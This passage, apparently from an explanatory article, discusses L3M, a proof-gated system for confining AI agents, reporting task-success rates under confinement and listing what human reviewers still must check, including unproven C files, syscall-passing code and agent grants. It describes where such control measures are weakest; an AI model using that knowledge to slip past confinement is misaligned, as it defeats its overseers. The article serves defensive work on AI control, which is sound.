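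Another drawback of L3M is that agents complete fewer tasks. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents solved 27.0% of the tasks when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance, and 41.7% when they had a shell. Claude Code solved 59.5% with all its permission checks off. The team had not yet tuned L3M for performance, so part of the gap to Claude Code may close. Still, organisations that confine agents this tightly should expect them to fail at some tasks they could otherwise do.

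The objection is therefore strongest for large runtimes that change every day and have no specification. Their developers must slow down, move the enforcing code into a smaller part that changes less often, or rely on review. For a kernel, a small orchestrator or a policy checker, the evidence suggests that proofs would delay changes by hours or days, which seems acceptable for code that everything else depends on.

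### What people still have to read

With a proof gate, people can skip reading most of the code and all of the proofs, but somebody still has to read the statement of *P*, its definitions and every revision that might weaken it. Cedar's model is about a tenth as long as the product, so a careful reader can finish it. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem were several times longer, even without the processor model.

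People also have to read the assumptions. L3M works out from each main proof whether the result depends on the proof checker alone, on compiled code, or on a named assumption about the outside world, such as Git returning data unchanged. If an agent's change adds an assumption, a reviewer can see it without reading the proof.

People need to read the code outside the proofs most closely, because nothing else protects it. In L3M, this code includes the six C files and the code that passes calls to the operating system. In seL4, it includes the assembly and boot code. People also have to read the grants they give agents and any request for an exception to the rules.

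This list is short, but it contains the hardest decisions. Eisenach and colleagues mention psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automation leaves people with only the most difficult cases and little practice at them. An organisation could give its approvers practice by regularly slipping deliberately weakened statements and grants into their work, which would also measure how many they miss.
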